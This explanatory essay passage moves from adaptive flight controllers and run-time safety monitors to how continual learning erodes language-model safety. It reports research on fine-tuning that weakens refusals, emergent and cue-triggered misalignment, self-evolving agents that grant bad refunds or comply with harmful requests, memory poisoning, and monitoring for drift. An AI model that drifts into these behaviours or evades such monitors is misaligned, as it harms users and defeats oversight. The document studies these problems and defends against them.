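In the equation this drift does no harm, and the error even gets smaller. A real aircraft also has unmodelled dynamics, such as a bending fuselage or a delay in the hydraulics. Suppose each command takes 0.1 time units to have an effect. The loop is then stable only for gains between 1 and about 15.1, and the gain drifts past the upper limit after roughly 930 time units. From then on x swings more and more widely. This makes x² larger, so k rises even faster, and the rule cannot lower it. With g = 100 the same drift takes about a hundredth of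 the time.

In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated adaptive controllers that theorists had recently proved stable. They added fast dynamics that the designers' models had left out, and found that small persistent disturbances could push the gains up until the system became unstable. The algebra in the proofs was correct, but the proofs applied only to an aircraft that matched its model exactly.

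Engineers call a controller robust if it stays stable when the model is somewhat wrong. A caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames the 1967 crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Slack linkages and slow actuators made the MH-96's rule fail in much the same way as the delay makes the rule fail in the example. The failure wasn't the same as the drift described above, though, because the MH-96's gain could fall as well as rise.

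### Keeping the gain within bounds

A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small. If k in the example stops changing whenever x is below 0.2, then with d = 1 the drift ends at k = 6, well inside the stable range, but a permanent error of 0.2 remains. The designer has to guess how large the disturbances will be, because with d = 3 the gain would climb to 16, which is too high.

Projection stops the gain k at a fixed limit. With a limit of 5, no disturbance can push k into the unstable range, but the controller can't compensate for as much damage. If the aircraft changed so that a = 6, gains between 6 and about 12 would still stabilise it, but the limit would rule out all of them.

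Leakage steadily pulls the gain down. With dk/dt = x² − 0.01k and d = 1, the gain settles at about 5.3. In calm air, though, the leak slowly erases what the controller has learned. Once k falls below 1, the error grows again until it is large enough to push k back up. The error ends up around 0.1, whereas the original rule would have brought it to zero. If engineers already know a safe gain, making k leak towards that gain avoids this.

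Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, used several of these ideas to redesign the X-15's controller. They started with conventional gains for ten points along the planned flight and added an adaptive part. Its leak begins only when the adaptive parameters exceed a set size. Their rule also calculates how much of the error comes from control surfaces that have reached their limits, and leaves that part out of the learning. This addresses one of the MH-96's weaknesses, since a higher gain can't help a surface that is at its limit.

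Dydek and colleagues simulated a flight in which the right tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness after 80 seconds. A reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight about as well as it did without the failure. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller.

The simulation is far too narrow to support that conclusion. It tested one failure, which the designers chose in advance and which matched the kind of damage their proof covered. The real disturbance was intermittent electrical noise, combined with a confusing instrument and a pilot under great strain. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. It does show that the new rule can handle one severe failure that the old rule cannot.

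### An adaptive controller on a Moon rocket

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon, uses a much more modest adaptive controller. The conventional controller does nearly all the work, and the adaptive part multiplies its commands by a single number, k. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA’s Space Launch*, give a simplified version of the rule that leaves out the limits on k:

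(1/c)·dk/dt = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

The signal y_e grows and raises k when the rocket responds too sluggishly. The signal y_s grows and lowers k when the engine commands contain rapid oscillations, which might come from sloshing fuel or a flexing body. The designers took the y_s term from the X-15 and another aircraft programme of the early 1960s. K_e, K_s and c are constants. The last term is a leak that pulls k back towards 1, where the conventional controller acts alone.

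Unlike the MH-96, the controller doesn't search for the edge of instability. In an early version, k had to stay between 0.5 and 2. Designers of conventional rocket controllers commonly require the rocket to remain stable if the gain halves or doubles, so the conventional design should tolerate every permitted value of k. The engineers could also switch off or remove the adaptive part.

These limits alone don't prove stability, because a system that is stable at every fixed gain can still become unstable if the gain moves back and forth at the wrong moments. VanZwieten and colleagues say the standard analyses of rocket stability weren't comprehensive enough for this reason, so they also used an extension of describing functions. NASA then had an F/A-18 jet imitate the rocket's slow response on more than 100 simulated ascents, and used the controller to suppress an unstable vibration in the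 jet's own structure.

The controller flew on Artemis I on 16 November 2022 and worked as intended. The rocket stayed within the range that engineers had predicted, so the flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal ascent. It is much weaker evidence about whether the controller could save a rocket in trouble. The main evidence for that comes from simulations and the F/A-18.

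### Neural networks that learned in an F-15

In a more ambitious project in the 2000s, NASA used a neural network to adjust the controller's gains in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The network's weights changed according to the difference between the aircraft's actual response and the response the designers wanted. This method didn't require diagnosing what had gone wrong. The network was a small sigma-pi network, which multiplies its inputs together in fixed combinations and adds up the products with adjustable weights.

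Software simulated the failures on an undamaged aircraft, either by suddenly making it less stable or by freezing one of the two stabilators, the movable surfaces of the tail. If one stabilator is stuck, a pitch command moves only the other, so the aircraft rolls as well. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports tests of this failure in formation flight, which demands precise control, with and without the network's learning.

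In the tests with reduced stability, learning improved the aircraft's stability margins. But Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that it brought little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive slightly late and make the swings larger.

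The Lyapunov example suggests why the two kinds of failure might differ. A loss of stability changes a, which is the kind of uncertainty the rule is designed to handle. A stuck surface changes the effect of the controller's commands and links pitch to roll, and the equation includes neither effect. It also leaves out the pilot. When the pilot and the network both correct the same error, each changes how the aircraft responds while the other is learning to control it.

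According to Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, the F-15 had a conventional mode, which ran the primary flight software, and an enhanced mode for the research software. To guard against faulty learning, a safety monitor compared the network's output with a window that could move only slowly. If the output jumped outside the window, the monitor held it at the edge and started a counter. If the network's output stayed outside for too long, the aircraft returned to the conventional mode. The monitor could therefore detect sudden changes without anyone having to understand the network's weights, although a slow drift might stay inside the moving window until it reached a fixed limit.

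### Handing control to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance is the general version of this approach. A complicated controller flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks its state. When the state reaches a set boundary, a simple, previously verified controller takes over.

The boundary has to leave enough room to recover. Suppose dx/dt = x + u, and u can't exceed 2 in either direction. A backup controller that applies u = −2 can bring the error down from any value below 2. At 2 or above, the error stays or grows whatever the backup does. If the monitor checks every 0.1 time units, the worst that a faulty learning controller can do between checks is apply u = +2. An error x then becomes

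(x + 2)e^0.1 − 2

The error stays below 2 until the next check only if x was below about 1.62. The monitor should therefore hand over control at 1.6, where the error can reach at most 1.98.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the learning controller works, which is the method's main attraction. The controller could be a single gain or a network with a billion weights that changes at every step. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them.

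They still need an accurate model of the aircraft. Suppose damage changes the equation to dx/dt = 1.5x + u. The backup can now recover only from errors below 1.33, so a switch at 1.6 comes too late. This is a problem because damage is the main reason for wanting a controller that learns. The F-15 team could avoid it by switching off the simulated failure, which gave the conventional controller an intact aircraft to fly. A crew with a real jammed stabilator could not do that. The engineers would have to verify the backup for damaged aircraft too, or accept that it protects against faulty learning only when the aircraft is undamaged.

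The boundary is also much harder to calculate for a real aircraft because the recoverable region has many dimensions. The computation needed to approximate this region grows in the same way as in the reachability analysis of liquid networks. If engineers draw the boundary very cautiously, the backup will keep interrupting a controller that is working well.

The X-15 had a crude version of this arrangement, with the pilot as the monitor. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the thrusters, but he apparently forgot. An automatic monitor might have detected that the control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate and switched off the adaptive controller, but it would have had less than 17 seconds to do so.

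### What European aviation rules cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approached machine learning more cautiously than NASA's research pilots did. Its current guidance, a 2024 concept paper, covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning in operation. The rules EASA proposed in November 2025 also start from frozen models.

A manufacturer can still use flight data to improve a frozen model by retraining it on the ground, testing the new version and submitting it as a change to the approved design. This resembles Cursor's release cycle, but each version requires far more testing and paperwork. Medical device regulators go further and can approve some changes in advance.

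EASA's approach to machine learning depends on evidence about a finished model, such as its training data and test results, and that evidence soon stops applying to a model that keeps changing. EASA's limit doesn't mean that learning in flight can never be safe, but an applicant would need to offer different evidence, such as a proof about the learning rule or a verified backup. The Space Launch System shows what such evidence can look like for one number with tight limits, but it is a NASA rocket and never had to satisfy EASA.

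### Why the proof doesn't extend to large networks

The cancellation in the Lyapunov proof works because the learned gain multiplies a measured quantity, so the controller's output is linear in that gain. The F-15's sigma-pi network is also linear in its learned weights, since its output is a weighted sum of fixed products, but a network with several trainable layers is not.

Even two weights in a row are enough to cause trouble. Let u = −w₁w₂x, and let each weight change according to its effect on the output:

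dw₁/dt = gw₂x²

dw₂/dt = gw₁x²

If both weights start at zero, neither changes, and the error grows without limit when a is positive, even though some gains would stabilise the system. Freezing every layer except the last restores the linear form, much as the Loihi 2 system learned prototypes on top of a fixed feature extractor. However, whatever the frozen layers fail to represent then acts as a disturbance and brings back the problem of drift.

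The proof also requires the designer to know which way the controls work. If somebody connected the surface backwards, the equation would become dx/dt = (a + k)x. Every increase in k would then make the error grow faster, and the larger error would raise k again. A language model can have a similar problem when its feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. Composer's reward favoured invalid tool calls over honest failures, so more learning made that behaviour worse.

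Flight controllers also have a better measure of error. Sensors measure an aircraft's rotation many times a second, and a smaller error is what the pilot wants. Nobody has a comparable measurement of whether a chatbot's advice is sound. Users react late and to only some of the answers, and they sometimes reward flattery. A proof that a model's measured error goes to zero would therefore be useful only to the extent that the measurement reflects the quality of its answers.

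The proof does not cover forgetting. V measures only the current error and the distance to one good setting of the weights, so it could keep falling while a large network got steadily worse at something the current data doesn't cover. A controller with many weights might perform excellently in cruise but respond poorly to the next engine failure.

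## How further learning changes a language model's safety behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, in a stage called pre-training. In the next stage, alignment, they use a much smaller set of examples and rewards to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and follow instructions. The same weights store what the model learns in both stages. Suppose an insurer then trains the model further on its claims. The training error measures only the answers about claims, so the model can stop refusing dangerous requests without the error increasing. The insurer may not notice, because people asking about claims rarely make such requests.

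Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers briefly train a model on a chosen data set and compare its answers before and after. Far fewer experiments follow systems that learn gradually from their own use, and most of those change only their notes or context, not the weights.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals whether the new data was harmful or benign, and that as few as ten examples could be enough. Newer models have the same weakness, according to Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests:

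| Examples used for training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Random choice | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 18.4% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 4.9% | 5.8% |

Both models still refused most harmful requests after training on a random selection, but Llama failed to refuse three times as often as before, and Qwen six times as often. Frontier models are far larger, and their refusal rates may fall by more or less than this.

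The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly it pushes on the weights. The usual training error has a slope of size 1 − p with respect to the score of the correct next word, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The slope is 0.1 if p is 0.9, and 0.98 if p is 0.02. An aligned model tends to answer in full sentences, so an example whose correct answer is the single word "positive" produces a large gradient even though it contains nothing harmful. Bach and colleagues found that many of the most damaging examples were short-answer tasks of this kind.

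Bach and colleagues' explanation is that alignment moves a model only a short way from its pre-trained state, and that large updates tend to pull it back. After training on the largest gradients, both models ended up closer to their pre-trained versions and further from their aligned ones. But when the researchers checked whether individual gradients pointed back towards the pre-trained weights, they found only modest correlations.

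They also moved the trained weights in 100 random directions to see how far they could go before refusals failed. Earlier work had found that refusals survive small changes to the weights and then collapse abruptly. With the largest gradients, Qwen kept 62% of its original safety margin and Llama 72%, compared with 83% and 88% for gradients near the median. A model that still refuses nearly everything may therefore be easier for later updates to push into collapse. Training doesn't move the weights in random directions, though, so the margin is only a rough guide to the effect of those updates.

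For each batch, the proposed remedy drops examples whose error is unusually high or low, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. In a sequence of four tasks, this cut the compliance of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 16.6% to 6.0%. Selecting examples at random cut it to 11.8%, so nearly half of the improvement probably came from training on fewer examples. Selecting those with the smallest gradients cut it to 3.0%, but lowered the average task score by 1.8 points.

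The method needs no safety data, which makes it attractive for a system that learns from whatever data it receives. But the median depends on the batch, so if nearly all of a company's examples are requests for one-word labels, the filter will keep the typical ones and will probably protect refusals less.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on harmful data in one narrow area can make it behave harmfully in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code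 for educational purposes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same effect in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40% of the time afterwards.

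Wang and colleagues explain this through personas, the many kinds of character that a model learns to imitate during pre-training. Suppose a model's behaviour is 99.9% helpful assistant and 0.1% malicious character. Suppose also that the assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious character 50%. If the model updated its mixture by Bayes' rule, the malicious share would rise from 0.1% to 5% after one example of insecure code, 71% after two and 99% after three. The calculation shows how training on a narrow habit can strengthen a whole character, although gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule and real fine-tuning takes far more than three examples. The persona explanation also fits the educational control, because a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a security class too.

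There is causal evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the test on four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rate of misbehaviour. These interventions change the model's activity while it runs and leave the weights learned in fine-tuning unchanged.

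### Good data can hide bad data

One possible remedy is to mix examples of good behaviour into the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the data set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. It also seemed easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and 120 examples of correct health advice left 0.5%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar benefit from mixing ordinary chat into harmful training data, after which only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

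All of these figures come from ordinary test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added cues from the harmful training data to the questions and got misaligned answers much more often. Their GPT-4o models, trained on mixtures of insecure code and good chat, gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with the 90% mixture and still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

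Another mixture contained 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user felt bored on a fishing trip.

Repair afterwards had the same limit. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to coding cues after training on another 10,000 examples of good chat. That casts doubt on the 120-example repair, but Wang and colleagues' most successful repair used secure code, which matches the context of the original fault. It also reduced insecure coding more than the health advice did. A developer who knows what went wrong may therefore be able to repair it more thoroughly than one who adds general good behaviour. The chat examples also answered ordinary requests for help, so these experiments don't show how well training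 on many refusals would work.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the harmful training examples that permits the behaviour, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on this task, so the bad answer no longer implies a bad character. Anthropic has used the method in training its production models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but that prompts worded like the instruction brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model wrote its own training answers or when the examples included reasoning.

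A system that learns from its users will normally receive a few bad interactions among many harmless ones. It could still score well on standard safety questions while a particular phrase or file format triggers the behaviour it learned from the bad interactions.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

Training can also spread a behaviour well beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from ordinary product development. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

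The reward for sounding nerdy unintentionally favoured the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers containing either word than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the use of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Some of the model's answers containing these words then became examples for later training, which reinforced the pattern.

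OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it too had the habit of using those words. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The poisonous-recipe model behaved badly only when given a cue, while the goblin mentions spread beyond the cue they were trained with. A developer therefore can't assume that a behaviour will stay limited to the context in which it was trained, or that it will show up everywhere. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. A slight loss of honesty would be much harder to spot, and users may even like the change, judging by the feedback reward in the sycophancy update.

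### Agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar damage in agents that improve themselves without anyone choosing harmful data. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model write coding tasks and then train on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the model's rate of safe answers gradually declined, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This experiment is among the closest to gradual learning in the weights, but its models started from base versions, which had not been through the usual assistant training and so had less safety behaviour to lose. The loss was clearer in an agent for operating a computer, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training on its own failures, but did neither afterwards.

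Safety training after further learning helped only a little. It raised the safe rate of one Absolute Zero model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before that learning.

Other agents became less safe even though their weights stayed fixed. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies that had succeeded. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Shao and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no notes, so some of the drop may come from having any long set of coding tips in the context. When told to treat its notes as reference material and decide independently, the agent refused 66.9% of the requests.

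In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A single lucky experience can apparently change how an agent that works from notes behaves, whereas the damage from self-training built up gradually.

Agents can also change the tools they use and the order of their work. One system learned to generate three answers to each coding problem and combine them. This improved its code, but the combining step favoured more detailed answers, including malicious ones, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Adding a safety instruction at that step raised the rate only to 13.1%. Shao and colleagues also offered agents public software projects with hidden malicious code. The best model refused 7.3% of them, or 69.0% when the prompt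 included a warning. That test measures an agent's ability to review code more than anything it has learned. For the warning to be useful, agents would also have to keep accepting harmless projects.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious kind of drift. They trained a small Qwen3 model to use a coding tool on hard maths problems, then gave it up to five easy problems on which the tool wasn't worth using. With that experience in its context, the model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The model had generalised a sensible lesson from easy problems to hard ones, with no malicious aim. Clearing the context would remove the lesson.

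### How soon a system drifts in use

None of these experiments shows how long a deployed system can learn from real users before its behaviour becomes unsafe. *Agent Drift* (2026) estimates from a simulation that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. By 500 interactions, 53% of the simulated financial analysis systems and 32% of the simulated enterprise automation systems had drifted. These numbers come from a model of how agents behave, so they shouldn't be used to schedule checks on a real system.

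*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in theory how an agent's notes can become inaccurate. An agent that keeps summarising its own summaries might turn "I like mild spicy food" into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites can reach Tε. Correcting the summary against an unedited log every N rewrites limits the total to about Nε, if the correction works. With ε = 0.001, correcting every 50 rewrites lowers the limit after 1,000 rewrites from 1 to 0.05. The log has to be accurate, though, and it would preserve a false statement from a user.

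Hostile users may attack a learning system before its behaviour has had time to drift gradually. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users set out to make it offensive, and within a day it was posting racist messages and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but its public explanation didn't describe how Tay learned. In some of the offensive posts, Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will attack a public learning system within hours, but it isn't good evidence that such attacks change the system's weights, because Tay's may not have changed.

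Attacks on stored notes are better documented. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a 2025 attack called MINJA, which planted false entries in agents' memories through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

### Whether learning after release could make a model safer

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on continual learning, sets out both sides of the question. The main concern is that developers choose the training data before release, but afterwards what the system learns depends on its job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded the same way might too. More speculatively, an agent that keeps its conclusions might reason its way to new values, then pass them to other copies through a shared memory.

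But a frozen model also keeps its faults. When users find one, the developer can change the instructions or wait for the next release. Instructions are a weak fix. GPT-5.5's goblin habit stayed in the weights despite an instruction that suppressed it, and OpenAI even published a command for removing that instruction. A system that could learn after release might get a lasting correction soon after someone noticed the problem. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that fast releases are possible, and the 120-example repair suggests that some corrections need little data.

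Continued learning could also help a system keep up with what people want. Users change their minds, move house and ask for things the developers never considered. But safeguards can hinder this. Lam and colleagues warn that a filter rejecting everything that contradicts an agent's established memory would also reject a user's new address.

The essay is much more optimistic about changes that people can read and that can move the system only a limited distance from the version its developers tested. An agent's written notes would give overseers something extra to monitor, and might help the agent explain its past actions more accurately. For systems that change their weights, the essay suggests a small amount of training in good character before each daily release. This is still a proposal, and the experiments on mixed data are a reason for caution, because regular training on good behaviour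 might remove the visible faults but leave those that appear only in response to a cue.

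## Testing a model that keeps changing

A developer who adds a little safety training before each daily release still has to find out whether it worked. A test of one version supports a claim about a later version only if the two are the same, or if something limits how far the later one can have moved. If R(w) is the share of harmful answers from a model with weights w, then

R(w_later) ≤ R(w_tested) + D

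where D is the largest increase that the updates in between could have caused. Testing before release estimates R(w_tested). For a frozen model D is zero, as long as people keep asking the same kinds of question. For a model that learns in use, D could be large until somebody shows otherwise.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Users occasionally push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and they are usually legitimate, such as annoyed developers trying to get their work done. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody is attacking it. Six months after release, its weights have changed, and the evaluators' report on its refusals describes a version no longer in use.

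### The cost of testing every version

Suppose that 1% of the approved version's answers to a set of risky requests are harmful, and the developer wants to notice if an update raises this to 2%. By the usual statistical conventions, the test should catch a real rise 80% of the time (its power) and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of independent answers it needs from each version is

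n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A sample of 2,300 would contain about 23 harmful answers at the old rate and 46 at the new one, and those counts typically vary by about five and seven, respectively, by chance.

Distinguishing between smaller rates takes larger samples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies from each model. The replies also have to be independent, and rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, the developer would need almost 7,000 replies instead of 2,300.

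A developer on Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Testing all of them would take about 4 million answers, which is few compared with the 400 million requests that Cursor Tab handles every day. False alarms are a bigger problem, because tests at the 5% significance level would produce about 88 a year even if the model never changed. Half of these would be apparent improvements, which the developer could ignore, but the other 44 might each delay a release. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%, the developer would need a stricter significance level and about 7,500 answers per checkpoint.

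### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Testing each checkpoint from scratch wastes information, because a slight excess of harmful answers in ten consecutive checkpoints is much better evidence of a change than the same excess in one. A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives. One common kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each harmful answer doubles the score, because a harmful answer is twice as likely if the rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the score falls below 1, the software resets it to 1, so a long run of harmless answers can't hide a later change.

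Suppose the developer collects 100 answers from each checkpoint, or 175,000 a year, and sets the alarm to go off at a score of 175,000. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm takes at least 175,000 answers on average, or one year. If the rate doubles, the alarm goes off after about 3,000 answers on average.

| Method | Answers per year | False alarms per year | Time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
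| Separate tests at the 5% level | 4 million | 88 | 80% chance at the first checkpoint |
| Separate tests at the stricter level | 13 million | At most 0.05 | 80% chance at the first checkpoint |
| Running score, 100 answers per checkpoint | 175,000 | At most about 1 | About six days |
| Running score, 500 answers per checkpoint | 876,000 | At most about 1 | About a day and a half |

Part of the saving comes from treating the starting rate of 1% as known. With that assumption, a separate test at the 5% level would need only about 980 answers. The running score works best for the change it was designed to detect. If the rate of harmful answers is below about 1.4%, the score still tends to fall, so a rise to 1.3% could go unnoticed for a very long time.

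The developer also has to keep comparing new versions with the approved one. If each checkpoint adds 0.01 percentage points to the harmful rate, no checkpoint looks worse than its predecessor, but the rate doubles in three weeks.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested sequential monitoring on Llama-Guard-3, a frozen safety classifier that labels each exchange with a chatbot safe or unsafe. Small add-on networks used the classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, and a sequential test checked for a rise in likely errors. In each run, the researchers gradually mixed a new category of harmful material into the traffic. They tested ten categories, with ten runs each. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of the traffic, by which point about 420 items from it would have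 arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no new category added. A simpler monitor that compared distributions of the classifier's scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, with no false alarms.

In a further experiment, new categories arrived one after another, and after each repair the researchers reset the monitor's baseline for normal traffic to include the latest one. In two of the five sequences, the last category raised no alarm. By then, the baseline included so much harmful material that more of it no longer stood out.

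### A separate model for every user

If each of a thousand users has a separate copy of the model whose weights keep changing, one round of the 2,300-answer test takes 2.3 million answers, because one copy's answers are weak evidence of how another would answer. Chan writes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that which kinds of testing are possible depends on the number of models and the frequency and size of their updates. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates once a minute. Testing every version at 2,300 answers each would take about 600 billion answers a year.

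A developer could test a random sample of the copies instead. If 1% of all copies have gone badly wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This works for gross failures that a few dozen questions would expose. To find copies whose rate of harmful answers has risen from 1% to 2%, the developer would still need thousands of answers from each copy in the sample. A good result for the sample also wouldn't show that a particular hospital's copy is safe.

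Chan suggests looking for tests that need fewer resources. Metamorphic testing checks that related inputs get related outputs, without requiring the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. This is useful for a system whose correct behaviour changes over time, but a car that broke the law in the same way by day and by night would pass. Chan writes that researchers haven't yet applied the method to continual learning, and that it probably isn't enough by itself.

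### Mapping where learning could lead

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can test a general-purpose system at every step of its learning when it learns separately from each user, so they propose studying the path its behaviour takes. They describe its behaviour at each moment by a profile of what it can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses requests. Learning changes this profile, and copies with different users follow different paths.

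Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a closed test environment, for many sessions. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, or would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off and run ordinary tests. Switching learning off also addresses much of the concern, shared by Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a system might learn from its tests how to pass them. Some of the concern remains because a developer who always releases the checkpoint with the best score is still selecting for good test-taking.

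The sandbox records would then serve as training data for a monitor. Each record contains a system's state, the interactions that followed, and the profile that evaluators measured later. After release, the monitor would estimate the chance that a particular copy will develop problems, ideally early enough for someone to pause its learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they cite one early example, in which Bigelow and colleagues predicted how a language model's behaviour would shift as evidence built up in its context.

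The plan might fail because learning could be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a model start with refusal rates 0.01 percentage points apart and the gap doubles every session, it reaches about 10 points after ten sessions. Measuring the starting rates ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions.

A learning system might also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. The standard example is Hopfield's circuits, which settle into different stable states depending on where they start. One sandbox run can be enough to reveal a bad attractor, but even many good runs can't prove that none exists. If 300 runs all settle into good behaviour, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar runs would end badly. If a million users each had their own copy, 1%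 would be 10,000 copies. An attacker can also search for a sequence of inputs that leads to a bad attractor, even if ordinary users would almost never produce it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues hope developers will design learning rules that avoid these problems. One option is a contractive rule, which brings two copies closer together when they receive the same data. The single-weight learner that tracks a moving target has such a rule, because every update shrinks the gap between two copies by the same fraction. But the effect of any single experience fades at the same rate, so a strongly contractive system would soon forget something it encountered only once. Other suggestions are to limit how much experience a system can accumulate before its next test, and to pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer make reliable forecasts. The limit is easier to trust, because pausing or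 reversing learning depends on a monitor that nobody has yet shown to work.

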